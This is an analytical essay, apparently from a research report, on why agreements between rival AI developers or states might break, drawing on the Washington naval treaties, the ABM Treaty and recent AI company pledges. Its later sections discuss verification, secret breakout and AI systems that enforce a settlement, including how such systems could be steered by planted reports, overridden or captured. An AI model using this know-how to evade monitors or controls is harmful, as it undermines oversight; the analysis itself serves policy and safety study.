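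The experiments leave out most of what surrounds a real settlement. The subjects had no rival who would respond to their choice, no treaty partner to let down and no public statement to contradict, any of which might hold a government to its plan. They also had no elections, which can replace the people who made the plan. A student who changes her mind after a few minutes still remembers why she chose the hedge, but the officials who receive the monitors' report may be reading the settlement for the first time, and may see only the half that still applies.

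## What happened to treaties and AI companies' pledges when relative positions became clearer

Unlike laboratory subjects, governments and companies seldom record their plans where others can see them. But their treaty texts, exit notices, speeches and rewritten policies show who left an agreement, when, and what reason they gave.

### The naval limits of 1922 and 1930

Five powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) let each power keep the ships it listed by name. The United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those under construction. The United States could finish two ships of the West Virginia class, but once they were finished it had to dispose of the North Dakota and the Delaware.

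The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the resulting ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan as 15:15:10, though historians more often quote the ratio of permitted tonnage, 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted less. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in the smaller share because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific. An encyclopaedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, adds that Japan would have lost a shipbuilding race because its industry was weaker than America's. In this respect Japan resembled the weaker side in Forethought's example.

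The treaty ran until 31 December 1936. Any signatory could end it for everyone with two years' notice and without giving a reason, and all the powers then had to meet in conference within a year. In London in 1930 they went further, agreeing in Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* not to lay down replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936.

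In 1934 Japan asked for a naval ceiling equal to those of Britain and the United States, which refused. Japan gave notice in the last days of December, just in time to end the Washington Naval Treaty on the earliest possible date. Time magazine reported that the world had long expected this, and that the London treaty would lapse on the same day. A further treaty in 1936 tried to extend the limits until 1942 but had little effect without Japan and Italy.

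It is hard to find news about relative strength that could have caused Japan's 1934 decision to leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The parties could count each other's battleships in both 1922 and 1934. They were uncertain about who would win a building race, and they learned little about that because the treaty prevented one. An AI settlement that halted development would likewise keep the parties from learning who would have won, while one that let development continue and divided the proceeds would not.

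Japan was also behind when it left. It still had much less industry than the United States, so it doesn't fit the pattern of a leader that leaves because it can take everything. Its aims had changed. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and 1932, and officers who resented the ratio had become dominant in its navy. Katō had died in 1923, and most of the men who gave notice had not been among those who judged the limits worth accepting. A change of decision-makers can end an agreement even if no individual has reversed a preference.

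We also can't assume that the Japanese government of 1922 intended to keep the limits permanently, since the fixed term let each power reconsider them in the mid-1930s. Archival research might show whether Katō and his colleagues had a view about what Japan should do then, and in which circumstances.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty from a position of strength. In 1972 it and the Soviet Union had agreed to restrict defences against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to survive retaliation for a nuclear attack. According to DefenceTalk's summary, a 1974 protocol limited each side to one defended site, neither could transfer restricted systems to other states or deploy them abroad, and each would check the other's compliance by its own technical means, chiefly satellites.

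The ABM Treaty had no end date. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, a party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and state what the events were. The withdrawal clause, quoted in the American Society of International Law's commentary *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, let the withdrawing party decide for itself whether such events had occurred.

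On 13 December 2001, President Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the reason was the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states (Bush, 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). In the notice itself, the United States cited the need to defend its territory, forces and allies, and did not claim that Russia had become more dangerous.

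Relative positions had become clearer. The Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier, leaving the United States much the stronger of the original rivals, and missile defence had begun to look feasible. The announcement came just over a week after a third successful test of parts of a missile shield (PBS 2001). The successful tests made the option that the treaty ruled out more valuable, just as a favourable test makes a race more valuable in the examples above.

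Washington first tried to renegotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), Bush had to either get Russia's approval for tests that the treaty prohibited or give notice of withdrawal, and he gave notice after failing to get approval. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, had already indicated that the United States might use the exit clause if the two sides did not agree on changes within months.

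In the earlier calculations, the weaker side benefits from offering the leader better terms, because it would lose nearly everything in a race. Russia had less to fear from the US withdrawal. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision*, called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, since Russian missiles could penetrate such defences. If he meant it, Russia had little reason to make concessions to keep the treaty alive. But he may have been playing down the harm from a decision he could not stop.

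This looks like an incentive break carried out lawfully. A stronger party found that it would gain by leaving, sought better terms and then left. But it cited a threat from third countries as its reason. If its government had never thought about that threat in 1972, it could not have planned for it, and the exit was neither kind of break.

The ABM Treaty offers rare evidence of what a party planned. In May 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, formally stated that a failure to agree fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests and would be a basis for withdrawal. No such agreement was reached in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. However, Smith's statement was partly a bargaining move, and he said only that withdrawal would be justified, so staying was consistent with it.

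| | Naval limits | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms | Named capital ships kept, others scrapped; no replacements laid down 1931–36 | One defended site each after 1974 |
| Exit | Two years' notice from the end of 1934; no reason needed | Six months' notice; the leaver states the "extraordinary events" |
| What had become clearer | Little about who would win a building race | Soviet collapse; missile defence looked more feasible |
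| Who left | Japan, which had the smaller share | The United States, the stronger party |
| Reason | Refusal of an equal ceiling | Missile threats from third parties |

### Whether the winner or the loser leaves

The two treaties suggest opposite answers about which side is likely to leave. Theory allows for both, depending on what the news is about. In Forethought's example, the settlement's value is fixed and the news concerns the race, so the side with better prospects in the race leaves. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the news concerns the agreement itself.

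In Bowen and colleagues' model, either party can quit at any time, and payouts arrive at random while the agreement lasts. The agreement favours one party, but at signing neither knows which. Each also has a safe alternative whose value does not depend on who is favoured. A party enters if it is optimistic enough about being the favoured one, and quits once it is convinced enough that it is not. When one quits, both receive the safe payoff. Bowen and colleagues have trade bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, where a member learns how the rules treat it only as disputes arise.

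Such agreements can therefore end too early or last too long. Vague rules make an agreement last longer by slowing learning, while precedents can shorten its life by making future rewards too predictable. Suppose the favoured party wins 80% of disputes, and a party leaves when its chance of being favoured falls below a quarter. If a party starts at even odds, one defeat lowers its chance to 0.2, and it leaves. If vaguer rules meant that the favoured party won only 60% of disputes, the losing party's chance would fall to 0.40, 0.31 and 0.23 after successive defeats, and it would leave after the third.

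An AI settlement could face both kinds of news at once. One signatory might learn that it would win the race, while another might learn that the monitoring rules or the benefit-sharing formula worked against it. Negotiators who worried only about the leader would miss the second danger. Japan's complaint about its ratio is arguably an example of that danger.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, asks how states can make and keep agreements when they don't know how the gains will divide. She argues that they can do so by including the right amount of flexibility, so that they can renegotiate once experience shows who is gaining. The more uncertain the division, the more reason they have to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate.

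Renegotiation is less useful when there is a lot of noise, which Koremenos defines as variation in outcomes that does not come from the agreement. If an economy grows or shrinks for many other reasons, a few years of experience reveal little about who benefits from the deal, and renegotiation takes effort without adding much information. In a case study, she finds this kind of uncertainty among the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, who chose the solution her model predicts. They gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, then met in 1995 and extended it indefinitely.

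The Washington treaty had a similar design, with a fixed term and a conference to follow. It ended at the first real opportunity. A renegotiation date helps only if both sides still want some agreement when the date arrives and acceptable new terms exist. For rivals in AI, such terms are less likely to exist as the outcome becomes certain.

Flexibility has another drawback for an ambiguity-averse party. In the urn example, a clause that reopened the terms after the monitors' report would let the government lawfully act on the preference it would have paid to restrain. Koremenos's remedy is therefore better suited to a settlement that the parties expect to outgrow than to one that they fear abandoning by mistake.

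### How often states leave

Most treaties never face a test as severe as either of these. In 2005 the legal scholar Laurence Helfer reported that between 1945 and 2004 states gave notice of 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Since 1975 there had been roughly one withdrawal every ten days. But of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member this way, so a few unpopular treaties accounted for many of the exits. The withdrawal rate relative to existing ratifications had held steady or declined slightly.

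A newer dataset counts only unilateral exits and lists 572 between 1945 and 2010. Over the same period there were 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties, so there was less than one exit per hundred ratifications. Helfer's total includes routine exits, such as leaving an old labour convention on ratifying its replacement, so the gap between the two counts does not show that exits became rarer.

Neither figure is a base rate for AI settlements. Helfer left out bilateral treaties, which end when one party leaves, so his count omits the ABM Treaty. It also omits Japan's notice, because his data start in 1945. The data include many technical conventions that no state would gain much by leaving. States also choose what to sign, and they can avoid commitments they expect to find painful.

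Helfer argues that an easy exit clause reduces the risk of signing a treaty, so more states join, and they may accept deeper commitments. But it also lets them leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this invest less in the agreement. Most exit clauses don't require a state to explain why it is leaving. Arms control treaties are the main exception, but even there the departing state usually judges for itself whether the conditions for leaving are met. Helfer also notes that treaty databases rarely record why a state left, and that finding out would take historical work on individual cases.

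Some states have quit international organisations and later rejoined. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and several Eastern European states left the UN's cultural and health bodies in the 1950s. All returned within a few years, often after paying part of the dues they had missed. They came back once the pressure to leave had eased, which is consistent with regretting an impulsive exit, as in a preference reversal, but also with their interests having changed twice.

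### Pledges whose terms depend on rivals

Treaties bind states to each other, but AI companies have mostly made promises alone, in documents they can rewrite, and several have made those promises conditional on what competitors do.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

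This promise is unusual because it asks the side that is behind to give up. It also depends on an estimate that nobody could make precisely. Suppose OpenAI's analysts put a rival's chance of success anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Only some of those estimates meet the condition, so the company could sincerely decide either way. A company with a single estimate of 0.55 would have to act, but one that admits it does not know the odds can wait until its lowest estimate passes one half. The clause also leaves OpenAI to decide which projects count as value-aligned.

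Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside. Euronews linked the company's reduced emphasis on AGI to a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. His argument explains the change of emphasis better than it explains the missing promise. A promise to help a rival requires nothing while no project is near AGI, and it becomes demanding just as its condition is about to be met.

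OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs, handles rivals differently. The April 2025 version lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The trigger is a release, which outsiders can observe, so there is less doubt about whether it has happened. However, one careless competitor is enough to set it off.

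Anthropic's policy began without such a condition. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company committed to pausing if it could not meet them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with a published roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". A pause now depends on Anthropic's leadership judging both that the company is ahead and that the danger is material.

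The reason given in the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise conditional, and that it could have written the condition into the policy from the start if it had always intended one. Defenders answered that a company gains little by binding itself if it cannot bind its rivals. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers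 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

In the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the danger is greatest when rivals are nearly level, which is also when neither has a lead that would trigger such a pledge. Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose two companies each put their own chance of being ahead between 0.3 and 0.7, and each regards itself as the leader only if its lowest estimate exceeds one half. Then neither pledge applies, although one of them must be ahead.

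Whether Anthropic broke a plan depends on what it had considered in 2023. If its founders had foreseen competitors that refused to pause and had still judged it best to pause alone, then in dropping the promise they changed their minds about a situation they had planned for. If they had made the promise in the hope that others would copy it, and would never have wanted to pause alone, then they dropped it once it had failed to influence anyone. If they had not imagined the competition of 2026, neither description fits. Kaplan's explanation is compatible with all three possibilities.

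### The commitments of autumn 2026

Companies and governments made several new commitments in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers accept embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had promised OpenAI would match the commitment. Matched pledges give each company less reason to fear slowing down alone, which was Kaplan's complaint about unilateral commitments. A limited search found no public account, up to early December, of evaluators working under either pledge, though one may exist.

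On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its contents. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was also considering making the framework binding.

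On 3 December, US officials met the signatories and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

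The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop its models or how much it may earn from them. A company that pulled ahead would save the cost of auditors by leaving but gain little else. If the accord is intact in a year, that will be weak evidence that AI companies can keep a settlement that requires a leader to give something up.

The talks between the United States and China are looser still. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed on a safety channel in September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to share practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept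 new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

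Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

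By early December the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they were competing over chips in the same week. They had not agreed on shares, transfers or limits, so there is not yet a settlement that either side could break.

Future signatories would also find it harder to establish their relative positions than the naval powers did. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, discusses how little rivals may know about each other's progress. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger because it makes miscalculation more likely, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger because it makes competitors cut corners on safety.

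Kreps's argument concerns conflict between rivals who have no settlement. Once they have signed a settlement that gives each a fixed share, clarity about their relative positions can weaken it, because ambiguity helps keep a cautious party from leaving. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think clarity will be hard to obtain anyway. The civilian and military uses of AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

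### The records that would tell the two breaks apart

None of these records alone shows whether a party's departure was an incentive break or a preference reversal. A public promise to stay is especially poor evidence, because a party that intends to leave when ahead also has reason to make one.

Historians would need private documents written at the time of signing. The most valuable would be a cabinet paper or set of board minutes that listed the likely outcomes and recorded what the party would want to do in each if it were free to choose.

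| Question for the archives | Incentive break | Preference reversal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the party privately want to do in this contingency? | Leave | Stay |
| Would it have paid to bind only itself? | No | Yes |
| What did it expect to learn, and when? | This news, or something like it | This news, or something like it |
| What do its estimates show after the news? | Leaving pays on the estimates it had planned with | It judges by a different worst case, or has dropped some estimates |

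The third question has the same answer in both columns because neither label fits a party that expected no such news. Historians would also have to check whether the same people were still in charge, which was not the case in Japan.

Estimates are the hardest part to recover. An intelligence agency or a company's forecasting team would have to keep its ranges as well as its central figures from before and after the news, along with its reasons for dropping any of them. From the central figures alone, nobody could tell whether a party grew more confident on good evidence or discarded its more pessimistic estimates. Documents' dates also matter, because officials who have decided to leave an agreement may change their account of their earlier doubts to suit the decision.

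Some of this material may be in national archives for the naval treaties and, to a lesser extent, the ABM Treaty, but for the AI companies it would be in board papers that outsiders never see. The board committees due to meet under the White House accord by 31 January 2027 could start such a record by minuting what each company would want to do if it were well ahead of its rivals or well behind, before it knows which it will be.

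## Proposed terms for AI settlements tested against both kinds of break

Historians may never learn which kind of break ended an earlier agreement, so negotiators need terms that guard against both. A term does so if, after any foreseen news, staying is better than leaving under every prior the party held at signing. The party will then plan to stay, and it will follow that plan whichever of those priors it keeps. It could still change its mind if it formed a new set of priors from scratch.

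Suppose a party to Forethought's even split thinks its chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7, and then sees two favourable tests. If it uses full Bayesian updating, it stays even without a penalty for leaving. An expected-utility party that started at 0.5 would stay only if it would lose at least about 14% of its resources by leaving. For a party using maximum likelihood updating, the loss would have to be at least about 36%. A negotiator who doesn't know which rule the other side uses has to plan for the 36% penalty.

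Forethought sorts the ways of making a deal last into four groups: balanced growth with retaliation, staged renegotiation, self-commitment through AI systems, and third-party enforcement or merging. It is unsure whether they would work but more hopeful than not, and expects the parties to combine them.

### Balanced growth and retaliation

In the first arrangement, both sides grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other tries to get ahead. It works only if each side can observe the other's strength, no single defection could be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. If it works, an incentive break never becomes attractive. The arrangement also limits preference reversals, because a party that stays near even odds prefers the even split under all of its priors.

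Uncertainty about retaliation can strengthen the deterrent. Suppose a government believes its rival retaliates against each violation with the same unknown probability, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. When it considers cheating, it assumes the worst case, 0.8. If it then commits a small violation and the rival does not respond, full Bayesian updating leaves the worst case at 0.8, but maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior of 0.2, under which no response was most likely. Rivals who rely on retaliation should therefore respond to small violations too.

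Forethought's main doubt is that one side could build up the decisive technology in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long the other side would have to respond. It tests Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower gains less from these ideas as the gap closes, so a follower that secretly kept going would need 12 months to catch up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and by month 24 catching up would take only 5.74 months. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month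 18.9, that monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones this point to month 31.8, well short of Plan A's five years.

These dates come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, but they suggest a problem with balanced growth. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Balance stops either side from winning in one move, but it also leaves less time to respond to a secret move. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can last only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to win.

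An expected-utility party could work out such a date at signing and plan to leave then, which would be an incentive break. An ambiguity-averse party might not sign at all. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start, so a party that thought the cost might be that high could judge the whole agreement by that possibility.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies a milder form of retaliation to companies. An intermediary would arrange deals to share computing power and data, and a company that bypassed it would risk losing access to future deals. The threat stops working once a company no longer needs partners.

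### Reopening the terms on a fixed date

Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with talks about the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad deal. But whichever side is stronger when those talks begin will get better terms, so both sides may race to become stronger.

The strength of that incentive depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose they divide the surplus evenly whenever they renegotiate. A side with a chance p of winning then receives

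5,000 + (10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))) / 2

An extra percentage point of p is worth about 9 units at even odds and about 180 when p is 0.9. At 0.9 it also matters more than twice as much to the weaker side, because that side has less. A renegotiation date therefore does little harm while the rivals are level, but a lot once one has pulled ahead. If the stronger side could dictate the terms, even a small lead would be worth racing for.

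The updating rule also matters. The table shows how a single test just before the talks would affect the side that passed it, if both sides used the same rule.

| Rule | Least the favoured side would accept | Its renegotiated share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, starting at 0.5 | 1,585 | 5,790 |
| Full Bayesian updating, starting at 0.3–0.7 | 336 | 5,170 |
| Maximum likelihood updating, starting at 0.3–0.7 | 4,100 | 7,050 |

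If the parties discard their priors, one test shifts about 2,050 units, so each party has a strong reason to produce good news just before the date. A settlement could reduce this incentive by fixing the test schedule in advance.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests how much such a contest matters. In its model, three laboratories race partly to win a prize for leadership and partly because each ignores most of the risk it imposes on the others. Removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap between racing and a coordinated pace. Removing it after the laboratories have taken the shared risk into account closes 39%. A date at which the leader can claim a larger share restores part of that prize.

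Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes an agreement that would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which AI development could safely resume. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Tying the next stage to safety gives neither side a direct reason to build a lead beforehand. But the states would settle the conditions after five years of news about who was ahead, and a state that expected to win could hold out for lax ones. Finke also warns that companies expecting a fixed end date would prepare for the restart.

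Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The clause protects signatories against an outsider that is catching up, and Finke would omit it if there were no such outsider. Notice periods can also give a party time to reconsider. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and changed its mind before the notice period ended, though it left ten years later. A delay would not undo the reversal in the urn example unless the government learned something new in the meantime.

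### A verified halt

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility.

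The draft would halt the race rather than divide the gains. Nobody knows today what odds each side would face if the race later resumed, so the proof that full Bayesian updating protects a fixed share does not apply. The draft's exit terms could still protect a settlement. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, other states may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

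If the others can carry out these threats, a state that leaves cannot race. Staying is then better under every prior, which prevents both kinds of break. The threats fail against a state already beyond its rivals' reach. Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that would take effect earlier. The two powers could install switches in each other's clusters that shut them down permanently, or make chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences.

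Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that much less enforcement would be enough. They argue that a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control over the technology and the end of democracy in the winning country, so each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

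Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better if q is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect. Incentive breaks arise in this game only if a state begins to doubt its rival.

Ambiguity aversion makes restraint harder to sustain, because a government's lowest estimate of q must exceed 1/9. Suppose it knows that q is 1/2 and plans to hold back. Inspectors then report on the rival, but the government knows only that they are right between 5% and 95% of the time. Under full Bayesian updating, its lowest estimate of q falls to 0.05 whatever they report. Restraint is then worth 0.5 and racing 1.05, so the government reverses its preference and races, even though the inspection was meant to reassure it.

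That range of reliability is extreme, but the assumed payoff from mutual restraint is also large. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the government would need q above 1/2, and much milder doubts about the inspectors could end its restraint. Inspectors can reduce this danger by measuring their error rates in joint trials before anyone relies on them.

Whether a leader is in a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state will build superintelligence if it sees a 10% chance of losing control but a 20% chance that its rival will build it if it doesn't. Gan assumes that each country gains from a joint pause but still has an incentive to advance secretly, which is closer to the leader's position in Forethought's example.

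### What inspectors should report, and when

Under a transfer, inspectors must establish who is ahead, but under a fixed share they only need to check that neither side is taking more than its share.

The table compares the two forms. In the transfer, the winner of the race ends up with 0 and the loser with 1. The party's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7 in the test row, exactly 0.5 in the planted report row, and the same as in the urn example in the monitors row.

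| News | Fixed share | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The party is certain to win | Leaves as planned | Leaves as planned |
| One favourable test that is right 80% of the time | With a share of 0.75, stays under full Bayesian updating but leaves against its plan under maximum likelihood | Leaves as planned under either rule |
| One side is ahead, but nobody knows which | With a share of 19/36, stays under either rule | Leaves against its plan under full Bayesian updating; stays under maximum likelihood |
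| A report that may be planted | Stays under either rule | Does not race, but may prefer a steadier deal |

The transfer fails after a single favourable test because the party had planned to leave after a favourable result and stay after an unfavourable one. This plan is worth 0.8 under every prior, while always staying is worth only 0.3.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario that resembles a transfer settlement. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and is close to an intelligence explosion, and China threatens war. They agree that the United States will slow down while China monitors it, and China might receive older AI models or a share of American growth. Because China does most of the monitoring, the United States learns little new about China and remains uncertain about the race. That uncertainty helps keep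 a cautious leader in the deal.

Scher and colleagues' draft would produce much more news. A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the coalition's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. This would help each power trust that the other was complying, and also estimate which of them would win if the agreement ended. The executive council must approve each inspection by consensus. Since its first members would be the United States and China, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

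*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* favours more selective disclosure. It argues that uncertainty about who would win encourages cooperation, and that the prospect of this uncertainty ending is dangerous because a side that expects to lose might take extreme measures. It proposes "structured transparency", in which rivals confirm that each is keeping within agreed limits without revealing the details of their systems.

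For a fixed share, that suggests inspectors should report only whether each side has kept to the limits, and nothing about its prospects. They should publish both sides' results together on fixed dates, since the order of results can sway a party that discards priors. They should report a breach at once, because Gan's follower could catch up within months and a report held until the next date might arrive too late. They should also say which side committed it, because reporting only that somebody has broken out would put both governments in the same position as the government in the urn example.

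Under a transfer, monitors can avoid that reversal by telling each government directly whether it is ahead. An incentive break is still possible, so a way to enforce payment should be in place before the monitors report.

### AI systems that carry out a settlement

Forethought suggests that each side could hand some decisions to AI systems. These systems could retaliate after a violation even when retaliation no longer served their owner, or damage their owner's assets if the owner broke the deal. A leader that wanted to leave the deal would then have to defeat its own system. A government that feared a preference reversal would want such a device even if its rival had none. In the urn example, the device was worth 1/12.

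Each side would have to trust a system the other had built, and Forethought questions how well either could check it. Forethought does not discuss how such a system should update its beliefs, but the designers would have to choose an updating rule, and that rule would affect when the system abandons the deal.

| What the other side needs to check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The range of odds the system starts with | A narrow, optimistic range makes it leave early |
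| Which priors it discards after news | Discarding the pessimistic ones can end a fixed share; keeping them all can end a transfer |
| Whether it ever rebuilds its range | It can reverse its plan while applying Bayes' rule correctly |
| Which sources it believes | Its owner or its rival can steer it with planted reports |
| Who can alter it or switch it off | Its owner overrides it once ahead |

Special hardware could help with the last of these. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. Rivals who could not agree on one design could each supply a processor and have the chip lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they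 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

Such hardware can show that the agreed software is running, but not that the software will make the right choice after unexpected news. The two sides could test this by feeding the system invented reports, but they could not try every possible report. A simpler system would follow a list that pairs findings with actions, such as a payment of a stated size if inspectors find its owner ahead. It would hold no beliefs about the race and never reconsider its plan, so it could not reverse it. Inspectors could also read the whole list. However, the system would have no instructions for situations the negotiators had left out.

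Forethought's final group of terms takes enforcement away from the two parties, who could build a joint military force controlled by AI systems bound to the settlement. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to be credible would also have been the most valuable target for capture, but Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could resist capture. The force would punish any departure, whatever the reason. It would still have to judge doubtful evidence, and a rival might plant false evidence to provoke an attack on the other side.

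The parties could instead merge their AI development into one project. They would then have no separate positions to learn about, so the news that causes both kinds of break would not arise. Finke points out that a merger needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could create a body more powerful than any single state.

### Limiting the cost of a mistake

A device that holds a government to its plan does so even when the plan is bad. In the urn example, suppose there is a chance m that signing was a mistake, in which case a bound government would lose the full difference between a good and a bad result and an unbound one would avoid that loss. Binding is then worth (1 − m)/12 − m, which is positive only if m is below 1/13.

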